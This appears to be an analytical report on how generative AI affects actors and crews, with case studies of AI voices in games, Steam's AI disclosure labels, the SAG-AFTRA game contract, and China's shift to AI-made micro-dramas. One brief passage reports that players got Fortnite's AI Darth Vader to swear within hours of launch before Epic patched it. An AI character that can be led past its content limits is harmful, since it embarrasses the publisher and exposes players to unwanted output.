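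Norwood is also less synthetic than its publicity suggests. Van der Velden performed the character by motion capture in the music video, so Norwood was closer to a digital costume there than to a synthetic actor. She calls *Misaligned* a "hybrid" of conventional film-making and AI, and says that AI can support such films only with substantial human skill and time, according to The Nightly's *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood to star in comedy feature film Misaligned*. She has an interest in reassuring the industry, but if she is right, wages will make up much of the film's cost.

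Van der Velden told CBS News that Tilly Norwood had allowed her to hire people (*Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*). Her team has grown sixfold in just over a year (Creamer, 2026, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer*). One recruit, Jeremiah Krage, played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies* and helped to develop Norwood's voice and personality for an interactive version. In December, the company was still looking for AI film-makers, creative producers and account managers. Few of these jobs would suit an extra who had lost a booking.

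The growth probably comes more from other work than from Norwood's acting. Krage is now developing new AI characters for entertainment companies, brands and commercial clients. No actor has yet protested against these new characters.

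## Voices and characters in games

Dialogue in a game can change with what the player does, whereas every audience of a film hears the same lines in the same order. A shopkeeper may need one remark for a player who has just robbed her and another for a player who has saved her village. Writers therefore produce far more dialogue than any one player hears, and actors record most of it alone, as thousands of short lines.

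### What voices cost

The table gives assumed costs for two invented games. In the large one, an actor's four-hour session costs $1,900, including benefits and agents' fees. The SAG-AFTRA minimum for the session alone is a little under $1,200. The actors record 60 lines an hour.

| | Large game | Small game |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $100 million | $200,000 |
| Lines in English | 60,000 | 1,500 |
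| Actors | $475,000 | $6,000 |
| Director, studio and engineer | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| Casting, editing and adding lines to the game | $300,000 | $4,000 |
| Dubs in eight other languages | $4,000,000 | none |
| Total for voices | $5,175,000 | $12,000 |
| Share of budget | 5.2% | 6% |

The English-speaking actors receive less than 0.5 per cent of the large game's budget. Doing without them and their studio time saves $875,000. If the game brings in $150 million, a 0.6 per cent fall in revenue would cancel that saving. The small game saves $8,000. If it brings in $300,000, a 2.7 per cent fall in revenue would cancel the saving.

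Many developers have no voice budget to cut. On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, 28 per cent of games get no reviews. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz estimates that the median game among the rest earns about $300. Few developers of such games could have justified spending $12,000 on voices.

Games also change later than films do. A designer may rename a weapon a week before release, and many online games add characters and objects every few weeks for years. If it costs $500 to bring an actor back in each of nine languages, one new line costs $4,500 unless the studio waits until it has enough changes to fill a session. Generated speech costs almost nothing per line, as it does for audiobooks, but in games the time saved may be worth more than the money saved.

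### Lines that nobody could record in advance

Some games need so many lines that recording them is tedious but possible. Suppose players can mark any of 800 objects, and their character then names the object aloud. With ten voices and nine languages, that makes

10 × 800 × 9 = 72,000 lines

Recording the lines would cost about $690,000 at the rates in the table. An update with 50 new objects would need another 4,500 lines. A studio that generates the lines is replacing recordings it could have bought, though it might otherwise have left the characters silent.

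No actor could record every reply for a character that answers whatever a player says. If a reply has 20 words and there are only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible replies. The open-ended conversation is therefore output expansion, but the character may still replace an actor who would have recorded a few dozen fixed lines for the same role.

The list price matters much more for characters whose speech is generated during play than for recorded dialogue. A recording costs nothing extra when another player hears it, but software has to generate new speech for each conversation. If 10 million players each hear five minutes of generated speech, the total is about 833,000 hours. That would cost about $740,000 at 89 cents an hour, the cheaper end of the prices for synthetic narration, and more than $10 million at $12.28 an hour, excluding the cost of the language model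 that writes the replies. Cheaper speech could therefore bring many more talking characters into games without taking much existing work from actors.

### The Finals and Arc Raiders

Embark Studios, a Stockholm company with more than 300 staff, has the best-known synthetic voices in games. It generated most of the commentators' speech in *The Finals*, a free shooting game released in December 2023. One of its audio designers said this let the team add a voiceover for a new idea in hours instead of months. Actors and some players objected, but the game attracted 10 million players in about two weeks.

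Embark used the technique again in *Arc Raiders*, which went on sale for $40 in October 2025. According to Insider Gaming, the studio hired actors and paid some of them to license their voices for text-to-speech, so the game's synthetic lines came from digital replicas of consenting actors' voices. The savings helped keep the game within budget, VICE reported in *Embark CEO Explains Which AI Assets Have Been Replaced in ARC Raiders*.

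The British website Eurogamer gave the game two stars out of five, largely because of the AI voices. Most other critics liked it, and it won Best Multiplayer at The Game Awards, as Unreal Engine (2026) notes. By January 2026 it had sold more than 12 million copies. Those sales would total nearly $500 million at full price, although shops take a share and some buyers paid less.

In March 2026, Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said the studio had replaced some of the AI lines with new recordings by actors. "A real professional actor is better than AI," he said, according to PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says a real professional actor is better than AI*. Embark still uses AI to try out, say, fifteen versions of a line before deciding which to record. In October it began remodelling characters to look like their voice actors, starting with Celeste, and used full motion capture for the first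 time, according to GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders is Updating NPC Models to Resemble Their Voice Actors*.

Embark still uses synthetic speech. In November its audio director, Bence Pajor, called recording every voice "not feasible" at the pace of development, according to GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges “Really Fair Criticism”*. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists* reports that the studio also argued actors would go crazy reading so many lines. Actors might reply that repetitive reading is part of their job. A game with these sales could cover even ten times the hypothetical $690,000 cost, so the delay is the more convincing reason for using synthetic voices.

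Embark could not know before release that its game would sell 12 million copies. It used synthetic voices while revenue was uncertain and hired actors for more of the work once the game had succeeded. A forecaster who counted only the AI lines at launch would have missed the actors hired later. We can't tell how many sales Embark lost by using AI voices, since nobody knows how the game would have sold with a fully human cast.

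### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its free online game *Fortnite*. A Google language model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. Jones's family had agreed to it. Within hours, players got Vader to swear, and Epic quickly changed the software to prevent this.

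The episode had no visible effect on *Fortnite*'s popularity, but a character inside a free game has no separate sales figures to examine. The most serious consequence may have been the union's response. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, alleging that it had replaced performers' work without notice or bargaining. The union pointed out that other actors had been imitating Vader's voice in games for years. The family's consent settled the rights to Jones's voice, but it didn't help impersonators who might otherwise have been hired.

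### The performers' strike and its contract

SAG-AFTRA was already on strike against major game companies when Vader appeared. The strike began on 26 July 2024, and AI was the last large issue in dispute. The companies had offered some protection, but the union said the offer left out many motion-capture performers because the companies could treat their movements as mere data. The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025, and 95 per cent of voting members approved the new contract in July.

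A company that has signed the agreement must tell a performer how it intends to use her digital replica, get her informed consent, and pay her at least a negotiated minimum for its use. For a replica that talks to players in real time, the minimum is 7.5 times the ordinary rate. If that means 7.5 session fees, it comes to about $8,800, far less than the cost of generating speech for millions of players. Performers can therefore affect a company's decision more by refusing consent than by charging the minimum.

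Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, and the company must then stop using their replicas to generate new material. This matters most for online games that depend on regular updates, because a studio could otherwise keep adding dialogue in the strikers' voices. Ordinary pay rose by 15.17 per cent immediately, with three further yearly increases of 3 per cent, so hiring people became more expensive, as it did for film extras.

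The companies that negotiated the contract included Activision, Electronic Arts, Insomniac, Take-Two's production arm, WB Games, Disney Character Voices and Llama, but not Embark. The contract binds only companies that have signed it, which leaves out most small developers and many foreign studios. The union offers a separate agreement for lower-budget games, but developers don't have to sign it. During the strike, the Chinese company HoYoverse recast English roles in *Zenless Zone Zero* after actors declined to work without the union's AI protections. Other people took those parts, as in the German dispute with Netflix.

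### What Steam's labels count

Since January 2024, Valve, the company that runs Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's store page. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* groups these disclosures by the game's release year.

| Release year | With a disclosure | Without | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 12,364 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 14,963 | 11.2% |
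| 2025 | 3,891 | 15,509 | 20.1% |
| 2026 so far | 12,611 | 18,134 | 41.0% |

The AI disclosures on Steam games from 2023 were all added later. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports an analysis of 63,600 releases, in which the monthly share of new games with a disclosure had reached 49.9 per cent by October 2026. Earlier that year, fragwyz had extended the trend and expected the share to pass about 50 per cent in 2027 or 2028. It almost reached that level in 2026, although the two counts may use slightly different methods.

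A 2025 figure of 7,818 games, or 7 per cent of the catalogue, still circulates. It comes from Lambe, a former Valve employee, according to PC Gamer's *The boffin behind Valve's Steam Labs*. It is higher than GaugeDB's figure for games released by the end of 2025, probably because Lambe included games that weren't out yet.

Games with labels account for about 77 per cent of the growth in releases between 2025 and 2026, but the number of games without labels also rose. This looks more like growth in output than substitution. It is weak evidence about hiring, because the games without labels may have smaller casts than before.

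AI voices appear in the labels of 1,707 games released since the rule began, according to We Love It's *AI Disclosures*. That is 9.6 per cent of the 17,797 labelled games and 2.3 per cent of all releases. By comparison, 66 per cent of the labelled games used AI for two-dimensional images and 17 per cent for translation. Only 389 labelled games generated content while people played.

Many of those 1,707 games would have had no actors anyway. *Kryonull*, a visual novel that PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* mentions for its AI-generated voices, is probably typical. But AI voices are more common in successful games. fragwyz read the labels of 138 AI games with at least 1,000 reviews and found that 24 per cent mentioned voices, compared with 8 per cent in a sample of 400 flops. About 33 successful games therefore used AI voices, and each sold at least 30,000 copies by the usual estimate of 30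 sales per review. Most of their developers could have paid for some acting, so a forecaster looking for lost work should start with these games. The forecaster should also include some unsuccessful games, because developers have to choose the voices before they know how a game will sell.

The labels give only partial information about the use of AI voices. Unless the developer adds details, a game with one AI-voiced shopkeeper gets the same label as a game with an entire AI-voiced cast. Nobody routinely checks developers' statements, and only 17 per cent of the Steam players whom Carless surveyed in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* believed that developers fully disclose AI images and sound. Valve clarified in January 2026 that tools used only to speed up development, such as coding assistants, need no label. A studio that tests dialogue with AI voices and then records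 actors therefore probably doesn't have to disclose this, even if it now books fewer recording sessions. The labels also don't cover games sold only on consoles or phones.

Part of the recent rise in the total also comes from games that added the AI disclosure after release. Among AI games with significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22 per cent had done so, many around the time of Valve's January change.

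### What developers think of it

Game makers have turned against generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's yearly survey, the share who thought it was bad for the industry rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, while the share who thought it was good fell from 21 to 13 and then 7 per cent. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports these figures, which presumably run against the interests of its authors, who have both co-founded AI companies.

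In 2026, 36 per cent of respondents to the conference survey used AI tools at work, about the same as the year before. Most of these users rely on AI for research, emails or code. Only 19 per cent of them (about 7 per cent of all respondents) generate assets with it, and 5 per cent (about 2 per cent of all respondents) use it for features that players interact with. Respondents are mostly professionals, so the survey provides little evidence about the hobbyists behind many of the AI labels on Steam.

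The games industry has had roughly 44,000 layoffs in four years. Among the survey's respondents whose companies had cut jobs, 6 per cent said the company had given AI as a reason. Companies may prefer to cite restructuring, but there is very little evidence that synthetic media caused most of these losses.

### The awards that Clair Obscur lost

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, sold about 5 million copies between April and October 2025. In December it won Game of the Year at The Game Awards. The much smaller Indie Game Awards also gave it Game of the Year and Debut Game, then withdrew both prizes because Sandfall had used generative AI during development but had told the organisers it hadn't.

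The AI images were placeholder textures left in the finished game by mistake, and Sandfall replaced them within days of release. Well-known actors voiced the main characters, and most players had bought the game before the dispute over the prizes began. The case therefore shows that a studio can lose a prize over a small amount of AI, but it doesn't show how players respond to synthetic performers.

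### Whether a label costs sales

Famous hits are a poor guide to an ordinary game's prospects. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, compared thousands of paid releases for the data company Game Oracle. Sales figures are private, so he used first-month review counts, which tend to rise with sales.

In the sample of 9,879 games from January to October 2025, those with an AI label received an average of four reviews and the others seven, according to Notebookcheck. Among games with at least 100 reviews, players' ratings were 84.6 per cent positive with a label and 88.3 per cent without. When Burton compared games with similar publishers, developer experience and type, the AI games had about 53 per cent fewer reviews, as PC Gamer reported in *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The gap was largest for the most accomplished developers and absent for low-quality games.

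Budget is the obvious missing factor, because a developer who can't afford an artist is more likely to use AI and also has less to spend on everything else. Suppose low-budget games get a fifth as many reviews as well-funded ones, and they make up 90 per cent of AI games but half of the others. Relative to a well-funded game, the averages are

AI games: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

other games: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60

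The AI games would then have 53 per cent fewer reviews even if no player cared about AI. Burton's controls for publisher and experience must remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

He estimated that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22 per cent. The 22 per cent figure, as PC Gamer reports it, can't be right, because a factor with that effect couldn't produce a gap of 53 per cent even if every AI game had it and no other game did.

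Players' survey answers also suggest a smaller effect. In Carless's survey of about 3,800 committed Steam users, 31 per cent viewed an AI label negatively, including 8 per cent who would refuse to buy the game. If all 31 per cent stayed away, sales would fall by 31 per cent, well short of 53 per cent. The loss could grow if Steam recommended the game to fewer people or if streamers avoided it. Otherwise, much of the gap probably comes from differences between the games.

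fragwyz compared games released in the same month and found that those with labels reached 100 reviews at only 55 per cent of the rate of the others. The ratio hadn't improved in two years, although the software had. Better tools may have helped careful developers while also bringing in many more careless ones. This comparison did not account for budget either.

Ratings and reviews show weaker signs of a penalty. Madanamootoo and Alla found that a sample of AI games had a median rating of 85.9 per cent positive, which they describe as typical of the catalogue. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) searched negative reviews for words connected with complaints about AI. It found at least one in 24 per cent of the negative reviews of labelled games and 14 per cent of those of unlabelled games. The gap in the overall rate of such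 words was narrower and could be chance, since the unlabelled group had only 19 games. The word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players used about bad games long before generative AI.

Suspicion of AI use can hurt developers who don't use it. *Shrine's Legacy*, a role-playing game released in October 2025, received negative reviews for AI content that its developer says it doesn't contain, according to VICE's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed*. The relevant loss in the threshold rule is therefore the extra risk of complaints from using AI, because developers who hire people still face some risk.

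Labels added after release allow a better test than any of these comparisons. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added its label 20 months after release, so its budget, genre and developer were the same before and after. If sales of such games fell faster after labeling than those of similar games of the same age, the label would be the likely cause. The test would still not cover the first month, when most games make most of their sales.

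## Chinese micro-dramas: a market that switched within a year

Chinese micro-dramas employed many actors and crew members until early 2026, when most producers stopped filming within a few months. This is the clearest case so far of software replacing screen performers, since most of the AI-labelled games on Steam would probably never have had actors. However, the most widely quoted statistic about the micro-dramas is weak evidence of lost work.

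### A format that suited the software

A micro-drama is a serial made for phone screens. A typical episode lasts a minute or two and ends on a cliffhanger, and a series often has 60 or 100 episodes, which in total run about as long as a film. The legal definition covers any serial with episodes under 20 minutes, according to 白 (2026), in *《微短剧发展管理办法》9月1日起施行*.

Short episodes hide many of the weaknesses of generated video. A two-minute episode can be made from only eight 15-second clips, and viewers are less likely to notice a distorted hand on a phone than in a cinema. Fantasy and time travel are popular subjects, and generating a battlefield costs little more than generating an office. Producers can also release a series in batches and change the story when viewers lose interest.

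Filmed micro-dramas were already quick and cheap to make. Shangguan Yunhao, a producer, helped make a 60-episode costume drama in five days for about 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), and it earned about 400,000 yuan, according to *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (旭日东升6831, 2026). An AI series had to compete with productions like this, a much lower standard than a Netflix drama.

Almost no new micro-dramas were AI-generated in early 2025, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026). Live-action production boomed that year. Hengdian, China's largest film studio complex, received 4,016 new micro-drama crews, up 237.5 per cent, according to 刘's *AI冲击下的横店：游客排队进组过戏瘾* (2026). By the end of the year, people there had heard about AI dramas and hesitated to start new projects, and many went home for the Spring Festival in February 2026 and did not come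 back.

ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 that month. *“影视寒冬”来袭* (关, 2026) treats the release as the point when generated video became good enough for most producers. The model cost about 1 yuan a second, more than some models already on sale, so a forecaster watching for the lowest list price would have had no reason to pick that month as the turning point.

In the first quarter of 2026, about 122,000 of the 128,000 new titles were AI-made. Seedance 2.0 can't account for all of them, because it was available for only part of the quarter. Some were probably animated "comic dramas", which older tools could make and which are less likely to replace screen actors. By the second quarter, nearly 90 per cent of AI dramas had realistic human characters, according to 中新网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026).

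### How a small team makes a series

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes the work at Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi. An employee types the word "script" into the company's system, which produces an outline from recent online trends and popular dramas. A team leader checks the outline before the system writes dialogue and storyboards. Artists then design the characters, costumes and sets, and save them in a library for later scenes.

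For each shot, an employee places the characters and objects in a three-dimensional space to set their positions for the video model. The written instructions describe the action second by second and specify the lens, lighting and camera movement. The model generates a clip quickly, but on demanding projects a team may spend hours or days correcting it. A separate model then scores the drama on more than ten criteria, including the strength of the cliffhanger and the risk of trouble with content reviewers.

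Independent teams rely more on their own judgement. The three people in their twenties who make *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery about monsters, spent nearly two months on its world, characters and visual style before releasing anything. They write the script, plan the shots and edit by hand. A typical episode costs 4,000 to 5,000 yuan, and one with large scenes can cost more than 10,000, according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026).

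Other teams work much faster. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about modern soldiers stranded around the eleventh century, reached 1,000 episodes within twelve weeks of its premiere in August 2026. Its six makers include a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). A count of actors' jobs would not include any of the six, but they are doing paid work that did not exist two years earlier.

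### What a series costs

Xinhua, the state news agency, puts the cost of a premium AI series in early 2026 at about a tenth of the live-action equivalent. *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心* (2026), 新浪财经's investigation of Hengdian's empty sets, cites an industry source who gave a smaller saving. *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) cites a third comparison, from a column on the business site Huxiu.

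| Production | Filmed, yuan | AI, yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-episode modern drama | 500,000 | 150,000 | 新浪财经 |
| 100-minute series | 500,000 to 1 million | 50,000 to 100,000 | Xu |
| *Guixu*, 12 episodes of about 8 minutes | up to 20 million | 200,000 | Xinhua |

*Guixu*, a science fiction series that one person without film training released in May 2026, has had 100 million views. Computing cost about 2,000 yuan per finished minute, or 192,000 yuan for 96 minutes. That is nearly the whole reported budget, so the budget seems to exclude the creator's own time. If he spent four months on the series and could have earned 10,000 yuan a month elsewhere, the full cost was about 240,000 yuan.

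The cost of 2,000 yuan a minute is surprisingly high. At 1 yuan per second of generated video, it would cover 33 minutes of footage for each finished minute. He may have used a more expensive model or a higher resolution, but he probably also threw away most of what he generated. Nobody would have given a beginner 20 million yuan, so *Guixu* is output expansion, and comparing it with a 20-million-yuan production is less useful for predicting lost work.

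According to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), several companies that tried AI found the savings disappointing. They had to regenerate shots repeatedly and the faces still looked stiff, so they went back to filming two or three series a month, with human actors in 90 per cent of each one. A company in Hangzhou films its actors for five or six days and uses AI to add effects and settings, which cuts its spending on effects and locations by nearly 60 per cent.

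Meanwhile, filming had become far more expensive. Zhang Pengfei, a partner in a production company in Zhengzhou, said the budget for a series had risen from about 200,000 yuan early on to between 1.2 million and 1.5 million in 2025. *郑州与横店之间* (嗅态, 2026) reports that an ordinary actor who appeared in a hit could raise their daily fee from 8,000 yuan to 16,000 within a week. An AI series at 150,000 yuan saves only 50,000 on the old budget but more than a million on the new one. The rise in actors' fees therefore widened the gap far more than any recent cut in the price of generated video could have.

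### What the 94 per cent measures

In November 2026 Cao Shumin, head of the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), said nearly 550,000 micro-dramas had come out in the first ten months of the year. That was about 17 times the total for 2025, and more than 94 per cent of the 2026 releases were AI dramas.

Dividing 550,000 by 17 gives about 32,000 titles for all of 2025. Six per cent of 550,000 is 33,000, the most that producers could have released without AI in 2026. On these figures, live-action output could have stayed level or grown while AI titles made up 94 per cent of releases.

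Based on the same figures, nearly all the AI titles added to total output rather than replacing filmed titles. If producers without AI would have filmed as many titles as they released in 2025, and AI replaced every one, those replacements would account for about 32,000 of the 517,000 AI titles, or one in sixteen.

A second official count makes the share doubtful. 财新网's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) gives quarterly figures from the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, alongside the regulator's.

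| Period in 2026 | Counted by | All titles | AI titles | Other titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | association | 128,000 | 122,000 | 6,000 |
| April to June | association | 239,000 | 153,000 | 86,000 |
| January to August | regulator | 430,000 | over 90% | under 43,000 |
| January to October | regulator | 550,000 | over 94% | under 33,000 |

The association counted 92,000 titles without AI by the end of June, while the regulator's figures imply fewer than 33,000 by the end of October. Xu noticed the conflict and suspects that the two bodies classify comic dramas differently. Neither seems to have published a definition.

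中新网, however, attributes the change to live action. It says the association's report describes a marked recovery, with live action growing from a tenth of the market to nearly 40 per cent and releases doubling between April and May. If all 86,000 of the other titles were live action, producers released nearly three times as many in three months as the whole industry did in 2025, which is very hard to believe. The total may include animation and old series that platforms re-released.

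### Counting the shoots

Counts of crews and new live-action releases are better evidence than shares. *显影｜横店人聚散* (关, 2026) gives weekly figures from the Hengdian studios, and *视线｜AI冲击下的横店* (魏, 2026) reports the change in live-action starts. 刘 gives figures from the research firm DataEye on new live-action titles on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
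|---|---|---|---|
| Live-action micro-dramas starting to film | early 2025 | early 2026 | −75% |
| Micro-drama crews at Hengdian | 150, August 2025 | 33, May 2026 | −78% |
| Micro-drama crews at Hengdian each week | nearly 60, October 2025 | about 20, October 2026 | −67% |
| New live-action titles on Douyin each month | 5,161, February 2026 | just over 1,000, June 2026 | about −80% |

The second row comes from 新浪财经. The third row is probably the most reliable, because it compares the same month in two years using a single source. It also fits the estimate of a director at Hengdian, who told 刘 that crews were down by 60 or 70 per cent. DataEye's monthly figures contradict the spring recovery that the association reported. Even DataEye's figures understate how fast filming stopped, because some of the series released in April and May were shot earlier.

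The widely repeated claim that Hengdian received at least 50 per cent fewer micro-drama crews in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier does not fit the 2025 figures. The studios received 1,499 crews in those months, so a fall of that size would require about 3,000 between January and May 2025. That would leave only about 1,000 for the other seven months of 2025, when Hengdian was crowded. The 1,499 crews average 300 a month, compared with 335 a month in 2025. The fall over those five months may therefore have been much smaller than half, with the worst of it coming later.

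Total production at Hengdian fell by only 24.84 per cent in the first half of the year, 魏 reports. Larger films and series kept some crews busy. Micro-drama producers may also have moved to cheaper cities, but Zhengzhou lost work too, and one company there went from more than 20 orders a month to 10, according to 嗅态.

Live-action starts fell by 75 per cent over the first quarter, but Seedance 2.0 did not appear until February, so some of the fall probably came before its release. 嗅态 reports that Hongguo, ByteDance's free drama app, cut producers' share of revenue by about half and withdrew some guaranteed payments. A series that reached 50 million on the app's popularity measure had earned 1 to 1.5 million yuan before the cut and earned 400,000 to 600,000 after it. Even a popular series with a budget of 1.2 million yuan could therefore lose money.

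Liu Zun, who runs DataEye's research institute, told 刘 that AI had accelerated the live-action industry's problems but was not their only cause. Leading actors' fees had reached 40 or 50 per cent of some budgets without producing more hits. Jiang (2026) reports in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* that Yin Jiaxuan, an actor, also blames lower investment and changes in platform policy.

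These causes are hard to separate from AI. A platform that can fill its app with AI dramas has less reason to pay well for filmed ones, so the prospect of AI dramas may have encouraged platforms to cut payments. Without generated video, companies would probably have responded to the cuts with cheaper shoots and lower fees, as they had in earlier slumps, and fewer of them would have stopped filming.

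### Pay, days of work and new trades

By July 2026, pay had fallen by more than 50 per cent for leading actors and by more than 80 per cent on average for mid-tier actors, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV cited in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026). Extras' daily wages had fallen below 100 yuan. It is unclear from the summary whether "pay" means a day's fee or total income.

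Actors' incomes can fall further than their daily fees if they also work fewer days. 嗅态 found that some actors' daily fee had dropped from 1,500 yuan to 800, and that they had worked only four or five days a month between March and May. An actor who used to work 20 days a month would have seen her monthly income fall by 88 per cent, from 30,000 yuan to about 3,600, while her daily fee fell by 47 per cent. CCTV's figure for mid-tier actors looks more like a fall in income than in daily fees.

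Reports about stars' pay are less consistent. 虎嗅网's *短剧演员大撤退* (2026) says their daily fee fell from 50,000–100,000 yuan to about 10,000. It calls this a fall of nearly 50 per cent, but those figures give a fall of 80 to 90 per cent.

Hengdian has registered about 150,000 extras, though many have presumably left. Li Jiao'e arrived in late 2024 and saw her daily pay rise from 135 yuan to 300. In 2025 she usually worked on four productions a month, but in March 2026 she had no work until the end of the month, according to 旭日东升6831. By June, extras in modern dramas were earning as little as 90 yuan (about $13) a day, 新浪财经 reports. Pay for featured extras, who have more to do on screen, fell from as much as 600 yuan a day to 300.

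Both wages and bookings fell, so a count of jobs alone would understate the loss. American extras have a union minimum that prevents such wage cuts. Hengdian extras can keep working by accepting lower pay, which also narrows the cost gap between filming and AI. However, extras are such a small part of the budget that even unpaid extras would not close a gap of several hundred thousand yuan.

Some actors now work at tourist attractions. Luo Xinyuan, 21, plays a martial arts heroine for visitors at Hengdian, for nearly 13 hours a day in the summer. She told Chen that she worries less than when she was always waiting for the next role. *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) reports that Liu Yuzhan became a delivery driver after several months without work. Others have gone into livestreaming or returned to their home towns.

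Crews lost work too. The Hengdian company Deyu made more than 400 live-action series in 2025 and has since cut its staff from over 200 to about 30. Jiang Yichen, a director, used to earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day and now earns 2,000 to 3,000. 嗅态 reports that editors have switched to AI production more easily than camera and lighting crews, some of whom tried it and gave up because they were too slow.

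The best-known actors have other sources of income. Micro-drama actors had more than 40 brand deals by the end of May 2026, nearly double the number for all of 2025, according to 虎嗅网. But one large company had ended its contracts with more than 100 of the 200 or so actors it signed in the boom. Several actors have complained of unpaid wages, but such complaints are common in any slump, so they are weak evidence about AI.

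Other disputes concern actors' faces and voices. Some performers had to hand over recordings and likeness data to keep working and then lost their jobs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026). The summary says labour disputes over AI are rising but gives no number.

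央广网 reports that companies also buy permanent rights to people's faces for 100 to 1,500 yuan. The top price is five days' pay for an extra earning 300 yuan a day. An extra with no bookings may accept it, and the producer then has a digital replica for far less than a day with a leading actor costs.

### Why producers keep making dramas that lose money

DataEye uses 50 million plays as the break-even point for an AI drama. Douyin gained 221,900 new AI and comic dramas in the first half of 2026, and 2,886 of them, or 1.3 per cent, reached that threshold. Xinhua concludes that the other 98.7 per cent lost money.

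That conclusion is too strong, because a single benchmark can't suit both a series that cost 10,000 yuan and one that cost 200,000. Fifty million plays also looks too high a threshold for an AI drama, since producers of mid-budget live-action series told 刘 they break even at a popularity score of 40 to 45 million, although scores and plays may not be the same. The true share of profitable AI titles is probably higher than 1.3 per cent, but other figures also suggest that few succeed. Zhang (2026) reports in *China Focus* that Huang Qiang, a vice-president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, counts about 2,450 hits among 490,000 releases, or 0.5 per cent.

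A producer can afford many failures if each one is cheap enough. If a hit pays 500,000 yuan, the middle of Hongguo's reduced range, and 1.3 per cent of titles are hits, the average title earns

0.013 × 500,000 = 6,500 yuan

This leaves out the small sums other titles earn and the much larger sums a few hits earn. Even so, 6,500 yuan is far below most of the budgets above. Selling a series outright may not help, because platforms pay 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for AI dramas that cost 30,000 to 50,000 to make, according to 旭日东升6831.

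The market as a whole looks healthier. DataEye valued AI micro-dramas at more than 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026. If the association's count is right and the second quarter's releases were evenly spread, about 224,000 AI titles came out in that time, for an average of roughly 98,000 yuan each. Much of that money goes to a few hits, and platforms keep part of it. Many producers presumably carry on because they hope to make a hit. Some local governments also subsidise their computing.

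ByteDance can profit from a micro-drama that nobody watches because, as Xu points out, the producer has already paid for the computing. ByteDance sells video from Seedance, runs the cloud service that generates it, and owns both Douyin and Hongguo. It also sets the payments that influence whether producers film or use AI. There is no evidence that it cut those payments to sell more video, but a forecaster should not treat revenue in the threshold rule as independent of the company that sells the software.

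The growth in output has also hurt performers indirectly. The whole micro-drama market was worth about 100 billion yuan in 2025, and Beijing's industry association expects more than 120 billion in 2026. If revenue grows by a fifth while the number of titles grows seventeenfold, revenue per title falls by about 93 per cent. A live-action series then competes for recommendations with thousands of new titles, even if producers would never have filmed any of them.

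Producers stopped filming while audiences still overwhelmingly watched live-action dramas. In the first quarter, AI dramas made up over 95 per cent of releases but only about 4 per cent of "core plays", a term that Xu warns the source does not define. Over the Spring Festival, there were about 50 AI titles for every live-action one, but the live-action titles had 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title. Since then, live-action series have found it harder to attract viewers. In 2025 almost any series on Hongguo could reach a score of 40 million, but few did in 2026.

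Success on phones has not carried over to cinemas. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI feature in cinemas, opened on 23 October 2026 and had earned only 1.8 million yuan by 11 November, or about 45,000 tickets at 40 yuan each. Its producer, Bona Film Group, calls it an experiment and is making another. October was a very poor month for all Chinese cinemas, so one failure proves little about AI. But cinema audiences have to pay for a whole film in advance, while phone viewers can start an episode for free and stop after ten seconds.

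### Consent, labels and review

Since 2021, China's Civil Code has prohibited using technology to forge someone's likeness without consent, and it gives voices similar protection. According to Xinhua, the rules on AI dramas require explicit consent to use a person's face or voice, along with approval before production, technical screening, human review and traceable records.

The first regulation specifically for micro-dramas took effect on 1 September 2026. It divides series into three classes by budget and subject (国家广播电视总局, *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行*, 2026). Producers of the most expensive series, or of any series on a sensitive subject such as the military or religion, must register the project before they start and obtain a licence before release. Mid-budget series also need official approval before release. Platforms themselves review low-budget series on ordinary subjects. Every episode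 of an AI-made series must carry a visible label.

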